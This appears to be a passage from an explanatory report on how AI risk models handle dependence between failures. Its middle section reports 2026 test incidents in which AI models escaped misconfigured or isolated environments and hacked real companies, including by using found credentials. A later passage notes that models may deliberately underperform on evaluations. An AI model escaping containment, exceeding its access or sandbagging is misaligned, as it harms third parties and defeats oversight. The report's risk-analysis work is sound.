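Kim and colleagues also simulated an all-of risk, in which every employer rejects the same applicant. Twenty employers each used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, all twenty would reject an applicant with probability 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Part of this 60-fold difference is legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should do badly with every employer. The simulation therefore measures how often rejections coincide, without separating mistaken rejections from justified ones.

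### Do alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

Alignment techniques are methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Since no single technique guarantees safety, many researchers favour defence in depth, which means using several techniques in the hope that at least one will work. To examine whether this hope is reasonable, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques with seven failure modes, which it defines as conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. If all the techniques had the same failure modes, combining them would add no protection.

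Their analysis is based on argument rather than measured frequencies. It can identify possible common causes, but knowing which conditions two techniques share isn't enough to calculate the probability that both fail. Suppose one technique fails if condition A or B occurs, another fails if A or C occurs, and the three conditions are independent. If A has probability 0.01 and B and C each have probability 0.09, both techniques fail with probability 0.018. If A has probability 0.09 and B and C each have probability 0.01, both fail with probability 0.090. In both cases, each technique fails about 10% of the time and the two share only condition A, but joint failure is five times as likely in the second case.

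The definition also requires only that a condition make failure possible, so techniques that share a condition might not always fail together. For example, two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception by an AI system might still catch different deceptions.

### One testing firm and four developers

In 2026, four competing AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. All four had used environments from the same outside firm, Irregular. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but a misconfiguration gave them access to the internet.

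Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, from a review of 141,006 test runs. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that built the tests. After a later review, Anthropic raised the count to four incidents, all in tests built by Irregular. OpenAI attributed its own incident to a misconfigured Irregular environment.

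Meta disclosed its own incident on 5 August. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, by Griffin and Metz, quotes a company spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for letting the model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet. Google then confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, in The Business Times, reports that one break-in happened because a fictional target had the same name as a real company. In the other two, it reports, Gemini searched the web for that name and found credentials that belonged to other companies.

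Irregular confirmed on 18 September that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that because the breaches came from one faulty test environment, they are evidence about how developers manage suppliers, whereas four developers separately losing control of their models would be evidence about what the models can do.

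In a Bayesian network, the supplier would be a parent of all four developers' testing failures. A model with a separate, unconnected node for each developer would treat four simultaneous failures as a very unlikely coincidence. But the shared supplier doesn't explain every incident that summer. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, notes that OpenAI's earlier breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a separate case, in which its models exploited an unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated environment.

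An analyst can't calculate the strength of the correlation between two developers' failures from these incidents, because that requires knowing how often both fail, how often only one does and how often neither does. The disclosures mostly cover cases where something went wrong, and suppliers whose shared environments worked properly did not make the news. The incidents are also a selected sample, since Anthropic began its review in response to OpenAI's announcement and Meta learned of its incident from Irregular.

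It isn't even clear whether to count runs, incidents or root causes. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario and says the disclosures are "not materially separate incidents", but Anthropic described three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who objected that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. Anthropic's first disclosure alone could count as six runs, three incidents or one misconfiguration.

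The misconfiguration counts as only one event for estimating how often a shared supplier fails, so it gives very little information. If an analyst treats it as one event in the three years since Irregular was founded in 2023, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one event every 120 years to nearly two a year. This estimate is also biased upwards, because the analyst chose to study Irregular after it had a failure.

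### Three ways to ask an expert about dependence

Where records are missing, an analyst can ask experts how strongly two factors are related. For the tests and the safeguards in the running example, the question could take any of these forms:

- If the tests have missed a dangerous capability, how likely are the safeguards to fail? (conditional probability)
- If you ranked many releases by the weakness of their tests and again by the weakness of their safeguards, how closely would the rankings match, from −1 to 1? (rank correlation)
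- If you picked two releases at random, how likely is it that the one with weaker tests would also have weaker safeguards? (probability of concordance)

The last two questions treat weakness as a matter of degree, with a failure occurring in the weakest 10% of cases. Under a Gaussian copula whose normal variables have correlation ρ, the answers are related by

rank correlation = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

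probability of concordance = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The table gives matching answers.

| Normal correlation | Safeguards fail, if the tests missed a capability | Rank correlation | Probability of concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.265 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Concordance is easy to explain, but a small change in an expert's answer can greatly change the implied failure rate. An answer of 0.55 implies that the safeguards fail in 15% of cases where the tests have missed something, while 0.62 implies 25%. Few people could say with confidence which number better describes their beliefs.

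Concordance and rank correlation also describe releases in general, while the risk depends on the worst ones. To estimate that risk from either measure, the analyst has to choose a copula, and the result depends on which one. If the probability of concordance is 0.585, the probability of a safeguard failure after a missed capability is 0.20 under a Gaussian copula, 0.29 under a Gumbel copula with failures in its dependent tail, and 0.31 under a Clayton copula. For two factors, the conditional probability avoids this problem because it describes the failures directly.

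People easily confuse the conditional probability of A given B with that of B given A. The two are equal when A and B are equally likely, but can otherwise be very different. Suppose tests miss a capability in 10% of releases and the system's weights are stolen in 1%. An expert who says that theft occurs in 20% of releases with a missed capability has given an impossible answer, because theft would then occur in at least 2% of all releases. She may have meant that the tests missed a capability in 20% of the releases with a theft.

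*Assessing Dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) used two experiments to compare six ways of asking people how strongly two quantities are related. Asking them to state the correlation directly was more accurate than the other methods, and participants found it easier. Averaging the answers from several methods could also improve accuracy. The experiments needed quantities whose true correlation was known, so they provide little evidence about failures that have rarely or never happened.

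Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) reviewed the literature on asking experts about dependence in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*. They found extensive guidance on asking about single uncertain quantities, but very little on asking about several dependent ones. They say that choosing which question to ask means balancing convenience for the modeller, consistency with the chosen model, ease of combining several experts' answers and the burden on each expert.

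For an all-of risk with three factors, the most informative question is how likely the third factor is once the other two have occurred. In the running example, several models give the same probability, 0.20, that the safeguards fail if the tests have missed a capability. But if both have happened, the probability of a late response is 0.275 under the release pressure model, 0.30 under the Gaussian copula, 0.49 under the Gumbel copula and 0.60 under the common shock model. An expert who can answer this question fixes the all-of risk without choosing any of these models. The question is hard because she has to imagine a release in which two things have already gone badly wrong.

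### Scoring experts on dependence

Analysts can test experts on quantities whose dependence is already known. Oswaldo Morales-Nápoles and colleagues developed a score that compares an expert's correlations with measured ones, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions called the Hellinger distance. For two quantities, with a stated correlation a and a measured correlation b, the score is

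1 − √(1 − [(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]^(1/4) / √(1 − ((a + b)/2)²))

It equals 1 if the expert is exactly right, and it falls as the two distributions differ more. Testing experts on dependence separately makes sense, because someone may know how often each of two components fails without knowing how often they fail together.

A good score doesn't guarantee a good estimate of an all-of risk. If the measured correlation is 0.265, an expert who says 0 and one who says 0.50 both score about 0.90. Suppose three factors each have probability 0.10 and each expert gives the same answer for every pair. Under a Gaussian copula, the first expert's all-of risk is then too low by a factor of six, while the second's is too high by a factor of less than three. The two experts also tie on the three-factor version of the score, at 0.85. For rare joint failures, the analyst should also compare each expert's implied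 joint probability with the data.

Few questions about AI risks have known answers that can be used to test experts. An analyst could ask experts how often two language models give the same wrong answer, or how often two monitoring systems miss the same simulated attack, and check their estimates against data. But experts who do well on these questions might not be good at judging how a company's teams fail together under pressure.

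### Correlations that cannot all be true

Correlations that an expert judges in pairs can contradict one another, just as pairwise probabilities can. Suppose an expert puts the normal correlation at 0.80 between tests and safeguards, 0.80 between safeguards and response, and 0 between tests and response. Let T, S and R be the three normal variables, each with variance 1. The variance of T − S + R is then

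3 − 2 × 0.80 − 2 × 0.80 + 2 × 0 = −0.2

A variance can't be negative, so no joint distribution has these correlations. More generally, if two of the correlations are a and b, the third must lie within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of ab. Here, the correlation between tests and response must be between 0.28 and 1.

The best fix is to show the expert this range and ask which answer she would change. She may have overlooked that tests and response are both related to the safeguards, or she may have overstated the two strong correlations. Her reasons for the change are also useful to the analyst.

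If the expert is no longer available, the analyst can adjust the numbers mechanically. Shrinking all three correlations by the same proportion until they are possible together gives 0.71, 0.71 and 0. Nicholas Higham's 2002 algorithm, a standard method, instead finds the closest valid set, about 0.73, 0.73 and 0.05. Both solutions are at the limit of what is possible, where any two of the variables determine the third exactly. The expert never claimed this, so the analyst should shrink the correlations slightly further.

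The analyst can also choose questions whose answers can't conflict. In a copula network, these questions are about conditional rank correlations along the arrows. The analyst could instead ask how strongly each factor is correlated with one named cause, such as release pressure. If that cause accounts for all the dependence between two factors, the correlation between them is c₁ × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are their correlations with the cause. If all three factors have a correlation of 0.515 with the cause, every pair has the familiar correlation of 0.265. This method guarantees consistency, but it assumes that no other shared cause matters.

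### Which results could supply a number?

The numbers from Knight and Leveson's experiment don't transfer easily to other failure rates. Their pairs of programs failed together 36 times as often as independence predicts. In the running example, where two factors each have probability 0.10, that ratio would give a joint probability of 0.36, but the joint probability can't exceed 0.10. Using the experiment's correlation of 0.02 instead gives about 0.012, only slightly above the independent value of 0.01. The experiment is therefore safest to use only as evidence that separate teams don't ensure independent failures.

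The leaderboard data record each model's answer to every question, so an analyst can count how often two particular models are both wrong, as well as how often they agree. These counts would be a reasonable starting point for estimating how well one model checks another on similar questions. They would be of little use for estimating whether tests and incident response fail together, which also depends on staff, budgets and deadlines.

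Dung and Mai's analysis and the Irregular incidents both suggest positive dependence between risk factors, which is a reason to add common causes to a model. Neither provides the probabilities for the model's tables, so an analyst currently has to rely mainly on experts to estimate how strong the dependence is. If experts put the probability of a safeguard failure after a missed capability between 0.13 and 0.32, the Gaussian copula gives an all-of risk between 0.002 and 0.016, an eightfold range.

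An experiment could narrow the range that the experts gave. Suppose a developer builds a dangerous capability into 1,000 test versions of a system and runs its tests and safeguards on each one. If the tests miss the capability in 100 cases and the safeguards fail in 20 of those, the 95% confidence interval for the probability that the safeguards fail when the tests do runs from about 13% to 29%. If the safeguards fail in 10% of all 1,000 cases, this is enough to reject independence. But most of the experts' range would remain.

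## How do published AI risk models treat dependence?

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate the risk that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so the product assumes no independence:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act on their own (0.65);
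- there are strong incentives to build them, and it is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that merely look attractive to use (about 0.3 for these two premises together);
- some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage (0.65);
- this grows until humanity has permanently lost control (0.40);
- that loss is an existential catastrophe (0.95).

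The product of the six numbers is about 0.05. A reader who mistook them for marginal probabilities could conclude only that the risk is between 0 and 0.40. These are the Fréchet bounds, since the lowest number is 0.40 and the six add up to less than 5.

A shared error in Carlsmith's estimates can still make their product wrong. If each of the first five probabilities should be 15% higher, the risk doubles. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

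### Drawing each estimate separately

In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), Froolow replaced Carlsmith's single number for each premise with the range of answers that different people had given. A program drew a value for each of the six premises, multiplied the values together and repeated this many times. The central estimate was about 1.6%. Froolow argued that we probably live in a low-risk world, with a small chance that we live in a high-risk one.

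That argument depends on drawing the six values separately. In the earlier chain of six steps, each conditional probability was equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.4. Drawing them separately gives a product above 0.20 in only 11% of cases, because at least five of the six values have to be high. If all six are always high or low together, the product is 0.53 in half of cases and 0.004 in the other half, so the chance of living in a high-risk world is 50%.

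Some summary statistics of a simulation don't show this difference. In this example, the average product is about 3.6 times as high when the inputs are positively correlated, but the geometric mean is 0.047 in both cases. The geometric mean of a product equals the product of the inputs' geometric means, so correlation can't change it.

Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander modelled Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for building and simulating quantitative models. An analyst with such a model and a survey can compare sampling each premise's value from a different respondent with sampling one respondent's complete set of answers. The second method is better if people who give a high answer to one question tend to give high answers to the others.

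### Maps and networks of arguments

Englander and Martin also worked on the MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks), which mapped the main hypotheses in debates about AI risk and the connections between them. Such a map can show a shared cause before anyone assigns numbers, because one hypothesis may have arrows to several others. Pilditch's network of AI risks also includes shared causes, so several risks can rise together.

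Meyer's 2025 thesis, AMTAIR, aims to automate this work by using language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. It proposes starting from independence and adding correlation where a sensitivity analysis shows it matters. This saves effort, but the usual sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time, so it can't find the important correlations. In the running example, raising one factor's probability from 0.05 to 0.20 moves the all-of risk from 0.0005 to 0.002, while changing only the dependence can move it from 0 to 0.10. The analyst therefore has to vary the dependence itself, for example by adding a hidden common cause and changing its strength.

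### What SaferAI's cyber models multiply

The most detailed published attempt to put numbers on such a model comes from the organisation SaferAI. In December 2025 it released both a general method, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and an application to cyberattacks, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The application covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, it estimates

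expected annual damage = attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The probability that an attack succeeds is calculated by multiplying the probabilities for its steps. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access, moving through the network and stealing data. Success is an all-of event, meaning that every included tactic must succeed.

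The researchers estimated each input first without AI and then with AI systems of increasing ability. They measured ability by the hardest task a system can complete on either Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) or BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten inputs at five levels of ability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model instead of human experts.

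They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the results more useful for relative comparisons, such as which risks to address first. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised expected damage above the level without AI.

### Does conditioning on the previous step suffice?

By the chain rule, each step's probability should be conditional on success at all the earlier steps. But Murray and colleagues argued that it is enough to condition each step only on the one before it, because failure at any step makes the whole attack fail.

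The running example, in which harm also requires every factor, shows that this doesn't follow. In the three models below, each factor has probability 0.10 and each pair occurs together with probability 0.02, so the shortcut gives 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.004 in all three.

| Source of the dependence | Late response, given a safeguard failure | Late response, given both earlier failures | All three, by the shortcut | All three, correctly |
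|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release pressure | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.004 | 0.0055 |
| One manager for everything | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| A separate shared resource for each pair | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.004 | 0.0037 |

The shortcut is exact if each step can succeed only if all the earlier ones have. For example, a thief can't leave a vault with gold unless she has entered the building and opened the vault. If we know she has opened the vault, we also know she entered the building. Carlsmith's later premises have this form, since humanity can't lose control to power-seeking systems that nobody has built.

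The steps of a cyberattack don't always have this form. The SaferAI researchers note that their sequence of tactics need not match the order of the attack, and that an attacker may use one tactic at several points. For example, an attacker who has obtained a password may have bought it before entering the network or stolen it afterwards. If success at one step doesn't imply success at the earlier ones, the shortcut also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the previous step has succeeded, the outcomes of earlier steps make no difference to the probability of the next.

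The experts' answers may account for dependence that the formula leaves out. An expert asked how likely a step is "given that the previous step succeeded" may picture an attack in which every earlier step succeeded. Her estimate is then conditional on all the earlier steps, and multiplying such estimates is correct. The result therefore depends on how the question is worded as well as on the graph.

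### The effect on estimates of uplift

SaferAI's main results are about uplift, the ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it. Ignoring dependence generally changes the two risks by different proportions, so the error doesn't cancel out of the ratio.

The most likely source of dependence in these models is the quality of the victim's defences. The researchers averaged over many computer networks because one specific network could not represent the variety of real ones. This averaging makes the steps dependent, since an attacker who gets through the first steps has probably found a badly defended company.

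Suppose an attack has six steps and half of all companies have weak defences. Without AI, each step succeeds with probability 0.8 against a weak company and 0.4 against a strong one. With AI, these probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.6. The steps are independent given the strength of the company's defences.

| Probability used for each step | Attack succeeds without AI | Attack succeeds with AI | Uplift |
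|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.047 | 0.178 | 3.8 |
| Given the previous step | 0.079 | 0.217 | 2.7 |
| Given all earlier steps | 0.133 | 0.289 | 2.2 |

Ignoring the dependence makes the estimated risk too low both with and without AI, but makes the estimated uplift too high. The error is proportionally larger without AI because the steps are then less likely to succeed, and dependence matters more for unlikely events. A relative comparison is therefore not necessarily more reliable than an absolute estimate.

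SaferAI limits the problem by fixing the type of attacker and target in each scenario. This removes the difference between an amateur and a state, or between a small company and a large one, but differences within each type remain.

Part of the dependence also comes from treating each step as a plain success or failure. Murray and colleagues point out that an attacker may gain access but leave traces that make later steps harder. Good preparation can make every later step more likely to succeed. In some scenarios they set the probability of successful preparation to 100%, because an attacker who fails at it never launches the attack, and asked for the later probabilities to reflect its quality. The quality of preparation then becomes a hidden common cause of the later steps. The average probability of each step can include its effect, but the correlation it creates is lost unless the experts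 condition on everything that came before.

### Benchmark scores as shared parents

In SaferAI's networks, the benchmark scores have no parents, and each has arrows to several steps. The researchers write that conditioning on these scores helps capture the dependence between steps. This is true when comparing AI systems, because a more capable system makes many steps more likely.

But the published results fix both scores, first at the level of the best systems of the time and then at the level of a system that can solve every task. Once the scores are known, they can't make the steps correlated, and the same is true of release pressure. The model leaves out any dependence that comes from differences between companies, attackers or software.

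An analyst can also enter a probability distribution over the scores, for example to represent a future system. The shared parent then creates correlation, but only between steps linked to the same benchmark. Cybench and BountyBench have no parents in the network, so it treats their scores as independent, even though a system that does well on one will probably do well on the other.

Suppose a future system is equally likely to score high or low on each benchmark. One step depends on Cybench and another on BountyBench, and each succeeds with probability 0.6 after a high score and 0.2 after a low one. The probability that both steps succeed is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if the scores are independent, but (0.36 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.20 if they always agree. A hidden variable for general ability, with arrows to both benchmarks, would correct the underestimate that comes from assuming independence. The researchers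 propose such variables for future work, mainly to combine evidence from several benchmarks.

### Alternative routes, extra attackers and shared campaigns

Sometimes an attacker needs only one of several methods to work. She might get into a network either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting faulty software, and may try both. SaferAI combines such methods with an OR gate that assumes independence:

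P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

This is an any-of calculation, so positive dependence makes the result too high. Suppose each of two methods works with probability 0.5 against weakly defended companies and 0.1 against well-defended ones, with equal numbers of each. Each method has a marginal probability of 0.30, and the gate gives 0.51. The correct answer is 0.47, the average of 0.75 for weakly defended companies and 0.19 for well-defended ones. The error is small, and it partly offsets the underestimate from multiplying the steps. If two routes share a visible step, Murray and colleagues calculate that step once instead of treating the routes as separate.

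For other kinds of dependence, their method paper describes using a common parent when the cause is known, such as the attacker's skill, and a copula when it is not. The researchers left copulas out of the cyber models for simplicity.

SaferAI also did not measure the covariance between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although it expected more people to attack when success is more likely. Such a link would raise the expected number of successful attacks, as in the earlier example of attempts and success rates. SaferAI's models include part of this effect, because the experts estimate both quantities for each level of AI ability and can raise them together. The models omit any further link between the two at a given level of ability.

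Some kinds of dependence leave the expected damage unchanged but alter the chance of a disaster. In one of the scenarios, criminals run phishing campaigns of hundreds or thousands of emails to steal passwords and sell them. Suppose a campaign sends 1,000 emails and infects five computers on average. If each email has an independent 0.5% chance of success, fewer than 1% of campaigns infect no computers. But all the emails carry the same malicious program. If security software blocks that program in 90% of campaigns, and 5% of the emails succeed in the rest, the average is still five, but at least 90% of campaigns infect no computers and the others infect about 50 each.

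Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may want to know the probability that damage exceeds some amount, not just the expected damage. Calculating that probability requires a model of how attacks succeed or fail together.

### One expert at a time

SaferAI handles dependence between estimates better than a calculation that mixes answers from different experts. For each simulated case, its program picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's answers. This amounts to multiplying each expert's answers together before averaging across experts, as in the earlier two-expert example.

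The method preserves disagreement between experts but not the connections between one expert's own doubts. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The researchers fit a distribution to each answer, and the program draws from each distribution separately. An expert who isn't sure whether AI tools work against well-defended networks may doubt six steps for that one reason, but separate draws treat her doubts as unrelated. In the earlier chain of six steps, drawing separately made the average about 3.6 times too low.

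Keeping each expert's answers together also lets one person strongly influence the average. If eight experts' answers imply damage of $1 million and the ninth's imply $100 million, the average is $12 million. In the ransomware scenario, the average of the human experts' distribution was above the middle half of the simulated results. This could be because a few experts gave high answers to several questions, or because individual answers had long upper tails.

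To find which input contributes most to the uplift, Murray and colleagues use a different calculation. They divide each input's average with AI by its average without AI and compare the logarithms of these ratios. The contributions add up to the logarithm of the product of the ratios. If the inputs are correlated, this product differs from the uplift in the simulation. Suppose one expert thinks that AI changes neither the number of attackers nor the damage per attack, and another thinks it multiplies each by ten. The average increase is 5.5-fold for each input, so the contributions account for a 30.25-fold increase in risk. Multiplying each expert's answers before averaging gives a 50.5-fold increase, and the comparison doesn't attribute the difference to any input.

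### A language model as nine scenarios' worth of experts

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario, where they could compare its estimates with human ones. For probabilities, the simulated experts stayed within 6% of the human experts on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, their estimates were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, which could reflect real agreement or a lack of diversity.

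Five personas of one model are not independent sources. The studies of correlated errors suggest that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Averaging the personas' answers can remove random variation, but not an error they share.

A small shared error becomes large when a model multiplies many inputs. If a language model underestimates each of ten inputs by 10%, their product is 65% too low. If it underestimates the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage per attack by 70% each, the result is too low by a factor of 37. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

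The published results contain a related error. In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the modelled risk is lower with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. They also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, which lowered the averages. Small decreases in several inputs then combined into a large decrease in the total.

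Checking the inputs one by one is unlikely to catch such an error. In an experiment for the method paper, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can spot a badly wrong number. But a reviewer would probably accept ten numbers that were each only 10% too low, since each would look reasonable by itself.

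### An error shared by every scenario

Murray and colleagues identify another common cause that would affect all their models. An evaluation may underestimate an AI system because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities, or because the system deliberately performed badly. Every risk estimate that relies on the evaluation would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other input if a model represented it explicitly.

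Suppose there is a 20% chance that the evaluations underestimate a system. If the errors in nine scenarios were independent, all nine estimates would be too low about once in two million cases. If all nine estimates rely on the same evaluations, they are all too low 20% of the time.

The shared error also affects the uncertainty about total damage. Suppose the nine scenarios have equally uncertain damages. If the uncertainties are independent, the standard deviation of the total is three times that of a single scenario, because high values in some scenarios offset low values in others. If all nine rise and fall together, the standard deviation of the total is nine times that of a single scenario. SaferAI does not publish a total for all cyber risk, but a regulator who added up the scenarios would have to assume independence, perfect correlation or something in between.

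### A network for setting risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a network organised around a policy question instead of the steps of an attack. It starts from a threshold that a regulator or developer might set, such as AI helping attackers faster than defenders can respond, and breaks it down into measurable variables. One variable is the increase in phishing caused by AI, which may depend on the availability of AI tools for attackers and on how well current systems detect phishing. The network would give the probability that the threshold has been crossed.

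This design can represent more kinds of dependence than SaferAI's. Defences can be separate variables, with arrows to everything they affect. An analyst could also reason backwards from an observed attack to its likely causes. SaferAI's network lacks some of the conditional probabilities needed for calculations of this kind. For example, it can't always give the probability of success at one step given success at another.

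The Berkeley proposal is still a plan, illustrated with example variables, so nobody can yet test whether its conclusions hold under different assumptions about dependence. Its phishing case study shows where those assumptions would matter. The researchers cite an experiment in which automated, personalised phishing emails persuaded 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for traditional ones. They also cite industry figures showing that the number of phishing attacks rose about fourfold between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025.

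To combine the two increases, an analyst needs to know how many of the attacks used the more effective method. If every attack in 2025 were as persuasive as the emails in the experiment, successful attacks would have risen about 18-fold, the product of the two increases. If only 10% were, and the rest still succeeded 12% of the time, the increase would be less than sixfold.

The proposed sources of evidence also overlap. The researchers suggest using capability evaluations to inform estimates of realistic content, personal targeting and automation, and assessments of current threats to inform estimates of targeting, automation and the volume of attacks. A misleading threat assessment would therefore distort the estimates of three variables at once, even if the events they describe were independent.

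Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for security products, and recommend combining diverse sources. Combining sources helps only if they don't repeat one another. The paper proposes letting an expert's opinion count as more or fewer imaginary observations, depending on the expert's confidence. If two experts each count as 20 observations but both rely on the same industry report, the network treats them as 40 observations when the evidence is closer to 20.

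### Is independence a reasonable default?

SaferAI and the Berkeley researchers later took part in a workshop of 22 experts. In the resulting report on open problems, published in September 2026, Jackson and colleagues write that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. They give the example of an AI system that is good at writing malicious software and so is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, which makes two steps of an attack easier together.

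The report also explains why modellers keep assuming that parameters are independent. Five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45, so estimating every correlation soon becomes impractical. Each estimate is also uncertain, and adding many uncertain numbers may make the model worse. The report gives this as a strong reason to use fewer parameters.

Modelling dependence takes fewer extra numbers if the modeller doesn't estimate every pair separately. For ten yes-or-no factors, a hidden common cause with two states makes all 45 pairs dependent with only 11 extra numbers. These numbers are uncertain, but leaving them out sets every correlation to exactly zero, which is a more specific claim than most experts would make.

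Workshop participants also favoured building several models of the same risk. According to the report, we can have more confidence in a result if models with different assumptions agree on it, and if they disagree, we learn which assumptions matter. This tests assumptions about dependence only if the models make different ones. Suppose three teams model the running example, and one sets every factor's probability at 0.08, another at 0.10 and the third at 0.12. If all three assume independence, their estimates of the all-of risk are 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0017. All are below a limit of 0.002, but their agreement is not evidence against the release pressure model, which gives 0.0055.

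The report suggests that models may be useful even when their estimates of total risk differ, as long as they rank interventions in the same order. Dependence can change this order too, as with the two interventions considered earlier in the release pressure model.

| Intervention | Each factor afterwards | Reduction in risk, assuming independence | Reduction in risk, with release pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
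| Better procedures | 0.06 | 78% | 2% |
| Half as much pressure | 0.075 | 58% | 49% |

Teams that assumed independence would all recommend better procedures, although reducing the pressure would prevent far more harm.
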